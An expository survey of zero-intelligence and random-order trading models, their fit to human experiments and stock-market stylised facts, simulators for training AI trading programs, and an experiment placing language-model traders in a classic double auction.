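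All of these trades are efficient. Each yields a surplus of 50, whichever buyer and seller meet, and once all ten buyers have a unit the market has realised the full 500. In competitive equilibrium the buyers would keep all of this surplus, but here the sellers get about half. Prices are spread evenly between 50 and 100 when they should all be 50, which gives a price dispersion (α) of about 58, compared with 3.5 in the last round among Smith's volunteers.

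In a full double auction, the average price also depends on how often each side makes a usable quote. As buyers leave this market, asks come to outnumber bids and pull the price down, though only an enormous excess of sellers would bring it close to 50. The ceiling on asks also matters, because if sellers could ask up to 1,000, very few asks would be low enough to trade, and buyers would have more time to outbid one another before a usable ask arrived.

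That ceiling has no economic meaning. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, calls it arbitrary and warns that a high ceiling produces many asks that no buyer can accept. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, the draft of their 2004 article on price controls, set the ceiling at 93, twice the equilibrium price of 46.5, to make supply and demand symmetric. They report that a higher ceiling raises prices slightly and has a negligible effect on efficiency.

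The error also occurs in less extreme markets. In the market that Brewer and colleagues used, buyers' values fall in steps of 15 near the top, while sellers' costs rise in steps of 5. This leaves much more room for trades above the equilibrium price than below it, so the random traders' average price of 67.0 was too high.

### Prices that never settle

Gjerstad and Shachat do not accept a last trade near equilibrium or a correct average price as evidence of convergence. They imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the morning pays $624 for a wheat contract, the next pays $371 and the third $736. This goes on all day until the last buyer pays $514, close to the equilibrium price, and much the same happens the next day. Nobody who traded there would say that the price had converged.

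They measured how much prices varied within a period, using the standard deviation, for ZI-C traders, people and programs with a simple form of learning:

| Traders | Periods measured | Median standard deviation of prices |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-C | 150 simulated periods | 8.53 |
| People | Periods 6 to 15 of five sessions | 1.70 |
| Belief-learning programs | 15 periods in each of ten simulations | 1.74 |

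Prices among ZI-C traders were thus about five times as dispersed as prices among people. The people had already had five periods of practice, and the comparison is meant to include their ability to benefit from it. Practice would not have changed the programs' results.

Accounts of the 1993 experiment still disagree on how closely ZI-C prices resembled human ones. Cliff wrote in 2022 that ZI-C markets were virtually indistinguishable from human markets on α as well as on efficiency, although his own work with Bruten had found large errors in ZI-C prices. Gjerstad and Shachat's figures make his claim hard to accept when the human traders have some experience. It is more plausible for beginners, since prices were also widely scattered in the first round Smith's volunteers traded.

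### What a little learning adds

The belief-learning programs in Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison are based on a 1998 model by Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. A seller of this type uses recent bids and asks, and the record of which ones other traders accepted, to estimate the probability that a buyer would accept each possible ask. It then multiplies each probability by the profit it would make at that price and picks the ask with the highest result.

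Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 estimates that an ask of 80 has a 20% chance of being accepted. Its expected profit from that ask is 6. An ask of 65 with a 60% chance gives 9, and an ask of 55 with a 90% chance gives 4.5, so it asks 65. Buyers choose their bids in the same way. The programs quote at random moments, which tend to come sooner when the expected profit is larger.

When most of the recent trades were near 60, sellers expect asks far above 60 to be rejected, and buyers see no need to bid that high. Both therefore quote closer to 60, which further narrows the range of prices they learn from. Gjerstad and Shachat also describe markets in which belief-learning sellers traded with human buyers. In one period, price dispersion was almost 20 times lower than in the median ZI-C period, but Gjerstad and Shachat chose that period because it had the lowest dispersion of the 75.

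Cliff and Bruten proposed an even simpler program, zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP), as a "slight upward revision" of the intelligence that convergence requires. A ZIP trader has a profit margin, which it adjusts after every quote. It doesn't estimate probabilities or keep a history of the market. *ZIP60* (Cliff, 2006) gives the full procedure, which works as follows for a seller.

1. The seller sets its ask by adding its margin to its cost. With a cost of 50 and a margin of 40%, it asks 70.
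2. Some trader in the market makes a quote, and the seller notes the price, whether it was a bid or an ask, and whether anyone accepted it.
3. If someone accepted the quote and the seller's own ask is at or below that price, it raises its margin, because it could probably have charged more.
4. If someone accepted a bid and the seller's own ask is at or above it, the seller lowers its margin, because a rival was willing to sell for less. It does the same if a rival's ask found no buyer and its own ask is at least as high.
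5. The seller sets a target price slightly beyond the quote it has just seen, with a small random element, and moves its ask part of the way there.

A buyer follows the same rules in reverse. Traders that have nothing left to trade can raise their margins but not lower them. A margin never falls below zero, so ZIP traders, like ZI-C traders, obey the no-loss rule.

Two numbers determine how far the ask moves in the last step. The learning rate β is the fraction of the distance to the target that the trader would like to cover at once. The momentum γ carries over part of the previous adjustment, so that a single odd quote doesn't throw the trader off course. If *p* is the current ask and τ is the target, then

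new adjustment = γ × (previous adjustment) + (1 – γ) × β × (τ – *p*)

Suppose the seller asks 70 and a rival accepts a bid of 61. The seller sets a target of 60. That is 10 below its ask, so with β = 0.2 the desired move is –2. If γ = 0.5 and the previous adjustment was –1, the new adjustment is –0.5 – 1 = –1.5. The seller now asks 68.5, a margin of 37%.

These rules correct the error in the market with 10 buyers and 15 sellers. Once the ten buyers have bought, five sellers still hold a unit. No one accepts their asks, so they cut their margins and keep the lower margins in the next period. The buyers see trades at prices below what they were prepared to pay and start to bid less. Both changes push prices down from 75 to near 50, where the sellers have no margin left to cut.

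Cliff reports that ZIP traders reached equilibrium in simulated markets where ZI-C traders had failed to, and Cliff and Bruten found that the ZIP traders' results were significantly closer to human data. This supports the view that random traders need some form of adaptation, but not much. But "a little learning" understates the design work behind ZIP. The program has eight parameters, which Cliff first set by educated guesses, and he arrived at its rules through introspection and trial and error. Later versions have up to 60 parameters, and Cliff used an evolutionary search to choose their values by scoring each candidate on α, so a low α from these versions is less surprising.

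Adaptive programs don't guarantee equilibrium prices either when they trade with people. In 2001, researchers at IBM put ZIP traders and a modified belief-learning program into markets with people. Cliff recounts in the 2008 lecture that these markets consistently traded away from equilibrium. The programs still did better than the people. On average, ZIP traders earned 103% of what they would have earned if all their trades had taken place at the equilibrium price, the belief-learning programs 102%, and the people 88%. A group can exceed 100% by gaining at another group's expense. There were only six experiments, two of them with ZIP traders, so the results are weak evidence about which program is better.

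### Gode and Sunder's case for random traders

Gode and Sunder value random traders because such traders can't adapt to a new rule, so they did not respond by giving their programs a memory. Their work on price ceilings shows why a trader that can't adapt is useful.

Around 1980, economists ran experiments with human traders to test price ceilings set above the equilibrium price. They found several effects that standard theory rules out, and attributed them to changes in how the participants bargained. Gode and Sunder repeated the test with random traders that ignored the ceiling, in a market that rejected any quote above it.

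A price ceiling of 47, just above the equilibrium price of 46.5, lowered the average price from 46.5 to 45.0. An example with one buyer who values a unit at 1 and one seller with a cost of 0 shows why. Random bids and asks between 0 and 1 produce an average price of 0.5. If the market rejects every quote above 0.6, the remaining quotes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the average price is 0.3. The traders behave as before, but the ceiling has removed the high prices that used to balance the low ones.

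Gode and Sunder list seven findings from the human experiments, and their programs reproduced five:

| Finding with people | Random traders |
|---|---|
| Prices bunch below the ceiling, with a tail stretching away from it | Reproduced |
| Prices rise in the course of a period | Reproduced |
| Prices vary less towards the end of a period | Reproduced |
| Efficiency stays close to 100% | Reproduced |
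| Some profit moves from sellers to buyers | Reproduced |
| If one side bargained better before the ceiling, it still does | Not reproduced: the programs all bargain alike |
| Prices briefly overshoot when the ceiling is removed | Not reproduced: the programs have no memory |

The results match in the direction of each effect but not in its size, and high efficiency was nearly inevitable. In the market that Gode and Sunder took from the human experiments, efficiency could not have fallen below 88% even if the traders had traded every unit they had. The result is still a useful warning, because experimenters had a plausible explanation in which sellers lowered their demands and buyers noticed, yet most of what they wanted to explain appears when traders do neither.

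Random traders also differ from people in how they respond to a price ceiling above equilibrium. Introducing one has no effect on a human market that has settled, whereas random traders would trade at lower prices for as long as the ceiling lasted. Gode and Sunder acknowledge this difference and suggest that people at first adjust too little to offset the new rule and later learn to offset it exactly. They also say that ZI traders are not meant to model people accurately, and that random traders and perfectly strategic traders are two benchmarks that "bracket the range in which human behavior lies". This is a good defence of random traders as a research tool, but it does not justify the 1993 comparison with human prices.

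According to Ladley, a 1996 study by Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman compared student markets with three models: random traders, traders of limited rationality and fully rational traders. The random model did well at explaining the order of trades and the results of sessions with inexperienced participants. The limited-rationality model better explained the sequence of bids and asks, and the fully rational model accounted for some effects in markets with unequal numbers of expert traders. None of the three adequately explained how prices form.

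### A market that never runs out of traders

If random traders' prices narrow only because the most eager buyers and sellers leave, the prices should not narrow in a market where those buyers and sellers never leave. Brewer and colleagues built such a market to test whether people's prices would still converge.

In each of three sessions, 16 Caltech undergraduates traded for two to three hours. Each student saw the offers that set their values or costs on a private part of the screen. As soon as a student used an offer, or after two minutes, the computer passed it on to another student. A buyer's value of 140, for example, therefore never left the market, and supply and demand stayed the same however much the students traded. The students knew only that new offers could appear at any time. The experimenters changed the values and costs during the session without telling anyone.

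With the values and costs described earlier, the students made 793 trades before the first change. Brewer and colleagues compared them with about 1.5 million trades between ZI-C traders under the same conditions:

| | ZI-C traders | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 78.3 | 81.2 in the first 100 trades, 63.4 in the last 93 |
| Standard deviation of prices | 26 throughout | 9.2 in the first 100 trades, 2.5 in the last 93 |
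| Average price after equilibrium moves to 180–185 | 176.8 | 164.7 |

The students' prices converged steadily, even though the Marshallian path no longer forced them to. The random traders' prices didn't converge, because each was a new draw from the same distribution. Brewer and colleagues conclude that people contribute something essential to convergence that ZI-C traders lack, but they don't identify it.

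The students' prices settled at 63.4, above the range of 55 to 60 that simple theory predicts. Brewer and colleagues explain this by the speed at which offers circulate. A buyer with a value of 140 trades quickly, so that value soon appears on another screen, while an offer that nobody can use sits for two minutes. High values therefore count several times over a session. When they weighted each value and cost by how often it had appeared, the resulting equilibrium matched the students' prices better. It was also close to the random traders' average, at 80 compared with 78.3.

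The random traders' average also responded to changed conditions. It rose when the equilibrium moved up, and ended closer to the new range than the students' average did, although the students had time for only 49 trades before that session ended. In another session, Brewer and colleagues made demand steeper but left the equilibrium range at 55 to 60. The students' closing prices and the random traders' average both rose, to 75.9 and 95.0 respectively. An observer who knew only the average price in each condition would have little reason to suspect that one market contained people and the other random number generators, but could tell at once from the dispersion of prices, especially its change over time.

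In an ordinary market, a single period cannot show that AI agents have learned anything, because the range of prices narrows towards the end of a period whether or not traders learn. The tester needs several periods, or a market that refills as this one did. If price dispersion then falls over time while the rules, values and costs stay the same, the agents are not quoting at random like ZI-C traders. Their strategy may still be simple, since ZIP traders can bring prices together by reacting to one quote at a time.

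## Which facts about financial prices random order flow reproduces

Nobody knows the equilibrium price of a real share, so researchers who simulate stock exchanges check whether their simulated prices show the same stylised facts as real ones. The usual reference for these facts is still a 2001 review by Rama Cont.

Most stylised facts concern returns. A return is the change in price over some interval, usually measured on a logarithmic scale, where a 1% rise is about 0.01. Real returns have fat tails, meaning that very large moves are far more common than under a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, it is only eight times rarer, because doubling the size of a move divides its frequency by 2³. The exponent is typically between 2 and 4, according to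 *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (Mike and Farmer, 2007).

| Stylised fact | With random orders alone | What improves the match |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tails | Appear in some models only | Realistic order prices and long runs of buying or selling |
| Negative skew: large falls outnumber equally large rises | Absent if buying and selling follow the same rules | Some difference between buyers and sellers |
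| Unpredictable direction: one return hardly helps to predict the next | Prices reverse too often | Cancellations, over long intervals |
| Volatility clustering: large moves follow large moves, up or down | Ranges from good to weak | Links between traders, in one model |
| Long memory in order flow: buy orders tend to follow buy orders for weeks | Absent if each order's direction is a coin toss | Investors who split large orders |
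| Concave price impact: doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price | Roughly the right shape | Feedback from recent trades |

A model that gives buyers and sellers identical rules cannot produce the negative skew in the second row, because it treats rises and falls symmetrically. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which describes a new market simulator, counts negative skew among the most robust properties of returns. The other rows depend on how the random orders arrive and how long they stay in the book.

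### A market made of random orders

In 2003 Daniels, Farmer, Smith and co-authors published a model of a limit order book that contains no strategy at all. Its traders send two kinds of order. A market order trades at once at the best available price, while a limit order names a price and waits in the book. The model has four main parameters:

- μ is the rate at which market orders arrive, in shares per minute.
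- α is the density of limit orders, in shares per minute for each unit of price. (It has nothing to do with the α that measures price dispersion.)
- δ is the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders. If δ is 1 per minute, an order that nobody fills lasts a minute on average.
- σ is the size of every order, in shares.

A new limit order to buy is equally likely to be placed at any price below the best ask, and a new limit order to sell at any price above the best bid. Orders arrive independently. Prices still follow a complicated path, because each order can change the best bid or ask, which limits where later orders can be placed.

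Two formulas connect the parameters to the market's behaviour. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, give the average spread as

s = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4)), where ε = σδ/μ

The ratio μ/α sets the scale of the gap between the best buy and sell prices. Market orders use up the waiting orders nearest the current price, so the gap widens when market orders arrive quickly and narrows when limit orders do. The number ε is the rate at which orders are cancelled relative to the rate at which market orders remove them.

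Suppose market orders arrive at 1,000 shares a minute, each order is for 100 shares, and traders cancel waiting orders at a rate of 1 per minute. Then ε is 0.1 and the bracket equals 0.61. If the cancellation rate doubles, ε rises to 0.2 and the bracket to 0.84, so the spread widens by about 37%. With μ/α equal to 0.1% of the price, the spread on a £10 share rises from 0.61p to 0.84p.

The second formula concerns the price diffusion rate *D*, the speed at which the variance of price changes grows with time:

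D = k μ^(5/2) δ^(1/2) σ^(–1/2) α^(–2)

Here *k* is a constant. Farmer and his co-authors found this relation by running simulations. Doubling cancellations raises *D* by 41%, which makes the typical price change 19% larger. Doubling the density of limit orders cuts *D* to a quarter, which halves the typical price change, and it also halves the spread. Farmer and his co-authors therefore suggest that regulators might calm prices by rewarding limit orders and discouraging market orders.

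### The test on London stocks

Farmer and colleagues built the model before looking at the data, then tested both formulas on eleven stocks from the London Stock Exchange. Their data covered 434 trading days between August 1998 and April 2000 and included about six million new orders and cancellations. For each stock, they measured the four parameters, put them into the formulas and compared the predictions with the stock's actual average spread and diffusion rate.

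The predicted spreads explained 96% of the variance in spreads across stocks, and the predicted diffusion rates 76% of the variance in diffusion. If the predictions are right, the slope of actual against predicted values on a logarithmic scale should be 1. It was 0.99 for the spread, with an error of 0.10, and 1.33 for diffusion, with an error of 0.25, so actual diffusion may rise slightly faster than the formula predicts.

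Real traders place most limit orders close to the best price, whereas the model spreads them evenly. To measure α, Farmer and colleagues had to choose a band of prices around the best quotes and ignore orders outside it. They describe the choice as more or less arbitrary. It affects the level of the predictions, so the test really measures how well the model predicts differences between stocks. The diffusion formula also applies only to short intervals. The model's separate prediction for long intervals fitted the data poorly.

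Real traders produced the order rates that went into the formula, so the 96% is not the share of the spread that has nothing to do with intelligence. A trader who expects bad news may send a market order instead of waiting, and one who fears trading with somebody better informed may cancel. These decisions change μ and δ, and therefore the spread that the formula predicts. Farmer and colleagues divide the problem into explaining prices from order flow, which they attempt, and explaining order flow itself, which they leave for later and expect to be harder.

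Ladley describes a similar division in a model he built with Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé. Random traders reproduced parts of the order book's shape and the tendency of similar types of order to follow one another. They did not account for how often traders choose each type of order, which Ladley attributes to strategy. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) distinguishes between properties that come from a market's structure and those that come from its participants' strategies. The spread depends on both, because strategy helps determine order rates and structure determines how those rates become a spread.

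The test also does not forecast anything. Farmer and colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas at one moment but does not predict their future values. They also compared different days for the same stock, but the results were hard to interpret because a stock's order rates vary less from day to day than they do between stocks, and they change slowly, which biases the estimates.

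The formula could still help a tester examine a market of AI agents. The tester can measure the agents' order rates and calculate the spread that random orders at those rates would produce. If the actual spread is much wider, something about the timing or placement of the agents' orders is responsible, not just their rate. Farmer and colleagues suggest a similar use on real exchanges, where an unexpectedly wide spread might point to improper behaviour by market makers.

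In the London data, price impact (the amount by which a market order moves the price) grew roughly as the fourth root of order size, so an order had to be 16 times as large to move the price twice as far. Rescaling orders and price changes using each stock's order rates put the eleven stocks on nearly the same curve, with an average deviation of about 8%. The model also predicts a concave curve, but one that varies more with ε than the observed curve does.

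### Prices that reverse too often

Random-order models are worst at reproducing the path that prices take. The clearest case is an even simpler model, which Maslov proposed in 2000 in *Simple model of a limit order-driven market*. At each step, one new trader arrives and chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to buy or sell and whether to place a market order or a limit order. A limit order goes a random distance from the last price, below it for a buyer and above it for a seller. Traders never cancel their orders.

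These rules produce fat tails and volatility clustering. Maslov measured clustering by the correlation between the sizes of price changes at different times. This correlation decayed as a power of the time between the changes, with an exponent of –0.5 in his model and about –0.3 for the S&P 500 share index. The model produces calm and turbulent periods even though its traders never react to volatility.

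But the prices do not move far enough. The Hurst exponent *H* describes how the typical distance a price moves grows with time. In an ordinary random walk *H* is 1/2, so the price moves ten times as far in an interval a hundred times as long. In Maslov's model *H* is 1/4, and the price moves only about three times as far. Maslov's explanation is that the longer the price stays in a region, the more limit orders accumulate there, and the price has to get through all of them to leave.

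A low Hurst exponent means that price changes tend to reverse. When *H* is 1/4, doubling the interval multiplies the variance of returns by √2, about 1.41, instead of 2. For this to happen, successive returns must have a correlation of about –0.29. After a rise of 1%, the price would on average fall by about 0.29% in the next interval. A program that sold after rises and bought after falls could profit from this without knowing anything about the company, as long as the gain exceeded the spread. On a real exchange, competition among traders would remove most of this profit.

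The model that Farmer and colleagues tested has the same weakness over short intervals, and they acknowledge that it offers arbitrage opportunities that real markets do not. They infer that real orders cannot be independent, because independent orders make prices reverse and real prices hardly do so. Buy orders must tend to follow buy orders, and researchers find this pattern in exchange data.

Slanina (2008), in *Critical comparison of several order-book models for stock-market fluctuations*, simulated several models side by side and measured them in the same way. Some of his results are:

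| | Tail exponent | Volatility clustering fades as | Hurst exponent over long intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stocks | About 3 | Power of 0.3 to 0.5 | About 2/3 |
| Maslov's model | 2 | Power of 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Maslov's model with cancellations | About 3 or more, but the largest returns are missing | Power of 0.62 | 1/2 |
| Orders spread evenly over a fixed price range | Far too low | Faster than any power | 0 |
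| Genoa model, with orders that respond to volatility | Adjustable | Exponentially, but very slowly | 1/2 |

Cancellations remove the old orders that keep the price from moving away, so *H* rises to 1/2 over long intervals. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a review, credits this idea to Damien Challet and Robin Stinchcombe, whose 2001 model also produced fat tails and volatility clustering. In Slanina's simulations, however, adding cancellations weakened the fat tails, and the power law disappeared when cancellations were frequent.

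The fourth row is a version of the model by Daniels and co-authors. The zero in that row is partly an artefact, because Slanina confined prices to a fixed range, which eventually limited how far they could move. In the Genoa model, traders place orders further from the current price when the market has recently been volatile. This produces a realistic tail for some settings, but volatility grows without limit if traders respond to it too strongly.

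Slanina concludes that no model fits all the data, mainly because none has a Hurst exponent near 0.6. That target is disputed, and Farmer and colleagues put the exponent for real prices close to 1/2, typically slightly above it. An exponent of 2/3 at every interval would imply a correlation of about 0.26 between successive returns, so traders could profit easily by following trends. The models that reach 1/2 may therefore be closer to real markets than Slanina suggests, though they still reproduce the tails or clustering poorly.

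### Adding a little behaviour

Farmer and colleagues call their programme a "low-intelligence" approach. They start with random traders and add behaviour only where the random model fails. Mike and Farmer took the next step by measuring how people on the London Stock Exchange place and cancel orders. They replaced three of the random model's assumptions:

- Buying and selling come in long runs. In the London data, the direction of an order helps to predict the direction of orders two weeks later.
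- Most orders are close to the best price, but some are extremely far from it, at half or double the current price.
- The chance that a trader cancels an order depends on how far the market has moved from it, on the balance between buy and sell orders, and on the number of orders in the book.

They worked out these rules from one stock, AstraZeneca, then fitted the parameters separately to 25 samples of London data, using only orders and never adjusting the model to match prices. For the ten samples with low volatility and a small tick size (the smallest permitted price step), the simulated returns and spreads were very close to the real ones. The average spread for Lloyds, for example, was 0.169% in the model and 0.171% in the market.

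The measured rules worked for fewer than half of the samples. For nine samples with higher volatility, the model's volatility and spreads were too low. One stock's average spread was 0.18% in the model and 0.65% in reality. In the remaining six, which had large tick sizes, orders accumulated without limit in the simulated book and prices stopped moving.

The model also helps locate the source of fat tails. When Mike and Farmer replaced the long runs of buying and selling with independent coin tosses, the tails became much thinner and no longer matched the data. They had already proposed that the runs arise because investors hide large trades by splitting them up, so that someone who wants to buy a million shares sends many small orders over days or weeks. If that is right, fat tails in this model depend partly on a strategy for hiding large trades, even though the simulated traders have no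 strategy. Slanina similarly criticizes the model for tracing fat tails to features of order flow that nobody has yet explained.

Volatility clustering in the model remained too weak. On a scale where 0.5 means no long memory, AstraZeneca's volatility scored 0.78 and the model's scored 0.64. Simulated returns were also too easy to predict, because the model has persistent buying but lacks the extra sell orders that absorb it on a real exchange. *Emergence of long memory in stock volatility from a modified Mike-Farmer model* (2008) confirms the weak clustering and modifies the model to produce long memory.

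Connecting the traders to one another can also improve the match, even if they still have no strategy. Wilinski and Kanniainen (2025), in *Agent-based model of information diffusion in the limit order book trading*, placed zero-intelligence traders on networks of different shapes. The stylised facts appeared on scale-free networks, in which a few traders have very many connections. Results on regular grids and networks with random links did not differ significantly from results without interaction. Since measured order flow and a well-chosen network can both reproduce the same facts, the facts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

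John Duffy and Utku Ünver used a similar approach in 2006 to study bubbles in laboratory asset markets. In these experiments, people trade an asset that pays a dividend after every period and is bought back by the experimenter at the end. If it pays $1 in each of ten periods and the final payment is $5, its value falls steadily from $15 at the start to $6 just before the last dividend. People nevertheless tend to pay more than it is worth for much of the session, until the price crashes.

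Ladley explains how Duffy and Ünver's near-zero-intelligence traders differ from ordinary zero-intelligence traders. They are equally likely to buy or sell at first, but become steadily less likely to buy as the session goes on. They have no reservation values and can buy whatever their cash allows. Their quotes combine a random number with an anchor, so they do not start afresh each time. With parameters estimated from the human experiments, these traders reproduced the hump-shaped path of prices and some other features of the data, in a few cases quantitatively.

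Ladley does not attribute these bubbles to the market's rules, because Duffy and Ünver added behaviour to their traders to get them. The traders' growing reluctance to buy, for instance, helps bring prices down at the end. But the result does show that a little added behaviour is enough to produce a bubble, so a bubble in a market of AI agents would not by itself be evidence that the agents were buying in order to resell at a higher price.

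### Simulators for AI traders

Recorded market data are of limited use for training a trading program because they do not change when the program places an order. Developers therefore want simulators that respond to its orders. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) lists training reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and testing execution strategies among the most important uses of simulated order books.

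Many developers check such simulators against stylised facts. *TwinMarket* (2025), a simulation with language-model investors, offers fat tails and volatility clustering as evidence that it reflects real market behaviour. *TradeFM* (2026) uses stylised facts to check both the streams of trades its model generates and the simulated exchange that executes them. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* uses a longer checklist, with seven categories of market-level facts and an acceptance criterion for each measure.

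A simulator can pass some of these tests whatever its traders are like. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) collected trading decisions from two language models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and fitted a simple trader to them. Like the language models, the fitted trader followed trends, copied its peers and tended to sell at a profit. When orders had a moderate effect on the price, returns were close to a normal distribution. When orders had a stronger effect, the same trader produced fat-tailed returns, with an excess kurtosis above 7 (a normal distribution has zero). A developer could therefore obtain realistic tails by adjusting that one setting, without making the traders any more realistic.

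The usual checks are also often loose. In *LOB-Bench*, Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025) object that researchers tend to look for a qualitative resemblance to real data, which makes it impossible to rank simulators. Their benchmark uses data for Alphabet and Intel shares to measure the distance between real and simulated distributions of many order-book statistics. The models they tested include a random-order model that Cont and two co-authors published in 2010.

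The random-order model did well on the prices at which orders arrive but much worse on timing and volume. Nagy and colleagues trained a neural network to tell real order books from simulated ones using any pattern in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the network scored about 1 against the random-order model and 0.83 against a modern generative model trained on a year of real orders.

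For training an AI trader, the most important property is how the simulated market responds to the trader's own orders. Nagy and colleagues measured how prices move after different kinds of order. The random-order model could not reproduce these responses, while the best generative model reproduced most of them. Another neural network did poorly. Its errors accumulated as the simulation ran, and the average gap between its response curves and the real ones was 126, compared with 2.45 for the best model.

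A simulator can produce fat tails and still get other things wrong, and a trading program will learn to exploit those errors. In a market like Maslov's, where prices reverse, it would learn to bet against every move. This would earn steady profits in testing, but trading costs could eliminate them on a real exchange. If large orders barely move the simulated price, the program will learn to trade too much at once. If volatility does not cluster, it will not encounter long turbulent periods in training.

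Some recent simulators model how the market responds to orders. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) presents one designed to produce realistic trading costs and profits. In it, the price impact of recent trades is concave and partly fades. The simulator also reproduces races between traders who react to the same event almost simultaneously. In the paper's case studies, a strategy's profitability depended heavily on the details of execution. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, asks researchers who use reinforcement learning to state their assumptions about delays, costs and the filling of orders, and whether the simulator matches the market they make claims about.

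Replaying real orders is a useful check on a simulator's mechanics. *EvoMarket* (2026) compares its simulated order books with records from the Chinese stock market at three-second intervals. But once a new trader's orders change the simulated day, there is no historical record to compare it with. Average responses to past orders, like those in *LOB-Bench*, are then the closest available evidence.

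If the simulated traders are supposed to represent people, developers also need evidence about how the traders behave. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* adds measures of individual investors' behavior. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) gives its simulated traders news and proposes to measure how much the news affects their orders and compare this with real markets. Traders who ignored the news would fail this test, even though they might pass a test of fat tails.

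A market-level pattern that is harder to reproduce can also help test trading agents. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) began with 1,000 rule-based traders and replaced some of them with traders that used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to buy or sell. A fixed rule still set their prices. In real markets, a share price close to its all-time high tends to precede lower returns. The simulation with language-model traders reproduced this pattern, which conventional traders had failed to reproduce.

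Hashimoto and colleagues changed the order size as well as the decision-maker, though. To save computing time, they used few language-model traders and gave them larger orders than the traders they replaced. A replacement test could separate the two effects by adding traders that place equally large orders but choose at random whether to buy or sell. If the pattern disappeared with these traders, the language model's decisions would be the likely cause.

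## Language-model traders in double auctions

Struski and colleagues filled Smith's 22-trader market with copies of a single language model, testing three models separately: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the markets fully reached competitive equilibrium, and the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced the most efficient one.

### Twenty-two copies of one model

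Each model traded in ten separate runs of five rounds. On each turn, the software randomly picks a trader who has not yet traded in that round, and that trader can submit a quote or decline. A bid that reaches the best ask trades at the ask price. A lower bid that still beats the best bid becomes the new best bid, and the exchange rejects all other bids. The same rules apply to asks in reverse. A round lasts at most 300 turns, or about 14 per trader.

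Before quoting, a trader sees its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and the market history. Its prompt includes instructions to maximise profit and never trade at a loss. But the exchange accepts losing quotes, so these agents can trade at a loss, as ZI-U traders can. The no-loss rule imposed on ZI-C traders is only an instruction here.

The table gives averages over the ten runs. The last row comes from the human market in Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962).

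| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Price dispersion (α), GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Price dispersion (α), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Price dispersion (α), GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
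| Price dispersion (α), people | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

In the first round, the GPT-5.4 traders' average price was $2.00, the equilibrium price, but they realised less than half of the surplus. Their market was the least efficient of the three in every round.

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved clearly closer to equilibrium. Their typical distance from $2.00 shrank from 55 cents to 23 cents, about where Smith's volunteers had started. ZI-C traders have no memory, so they could not produce a steady decline like this. Price dispersion in the other two markets has no clear trend and gives no such evidence of learning.

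### One cent at a time

Struski and colleagues attribute the low efficiency to how the agents bargain. Most new quotes improved on the best existing quote by a single cent. This preserves almost all of the possible profit, but a rival can beat the quote on the next turn, and bids and asks converge very slowly. Closing a $1.00 gap one cent at a time takes 100 turns, a third of a round.

The agents also passed up good offers. Gemini traders accepted a standing quote when the best bid and ask were about 50 cents apart on average, while GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.20. A buyer with a value of $3.25 can earn $1.05 by accepting the ask. A bid of $1.51 would earn $1.74 if a seller accepted it. If this is the buyer's last turn, the low bid is better only if its chance of being accepted is above 60%. GPT-5.4 traders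 nearly always held out, and rounds ended with trades unmade. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round, when five well-chosen trades would have realised the full surplus.

Over 90% of the improvements by GPT-5.4 mini's sellers were one cent, while nearly 40% of those by its buyers were larger than 25 cents. This probably explains why the average price began at $2.33 and was still $2.13 in the last round. Unlike the asymmetric markets that Cliff and Bruten studied, this market has symmetric supply and demand, so the likely cause of the high prices is the model's behavior rather than the market's structure.

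Although GPT-5.4 held out for single cents, whichever side quoted second almost always opened at the trader's exact reservation value, which would leave no profit. The trader could have opened at a better price and revised it later.

Of the three models, only Gemini exposes its reasoning as text. Words such as "strategic" and "increment" were more typical of turns when a Gemini trader made a small improvement, while words such as "immediate" and "secure" were more typical of turns when it accepted a quote. Struski and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the text may not reflect how the model decides. They also say that *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) interprets one-cent undercutting as a sign of collusion, and they warn against that interpretation.

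### Trades between the wrong partners

Missed trades do not explain the whole loss. A round with three trades can realise at most $6.00 of the $7.50, or 80%. The same calculation for each round's average number of trades gives a ceiling on efficiency:

| | Average trades per round | Highest efficiency with that many trades | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 79% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 93% | 70% |
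| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | Almost 100% | 87% |

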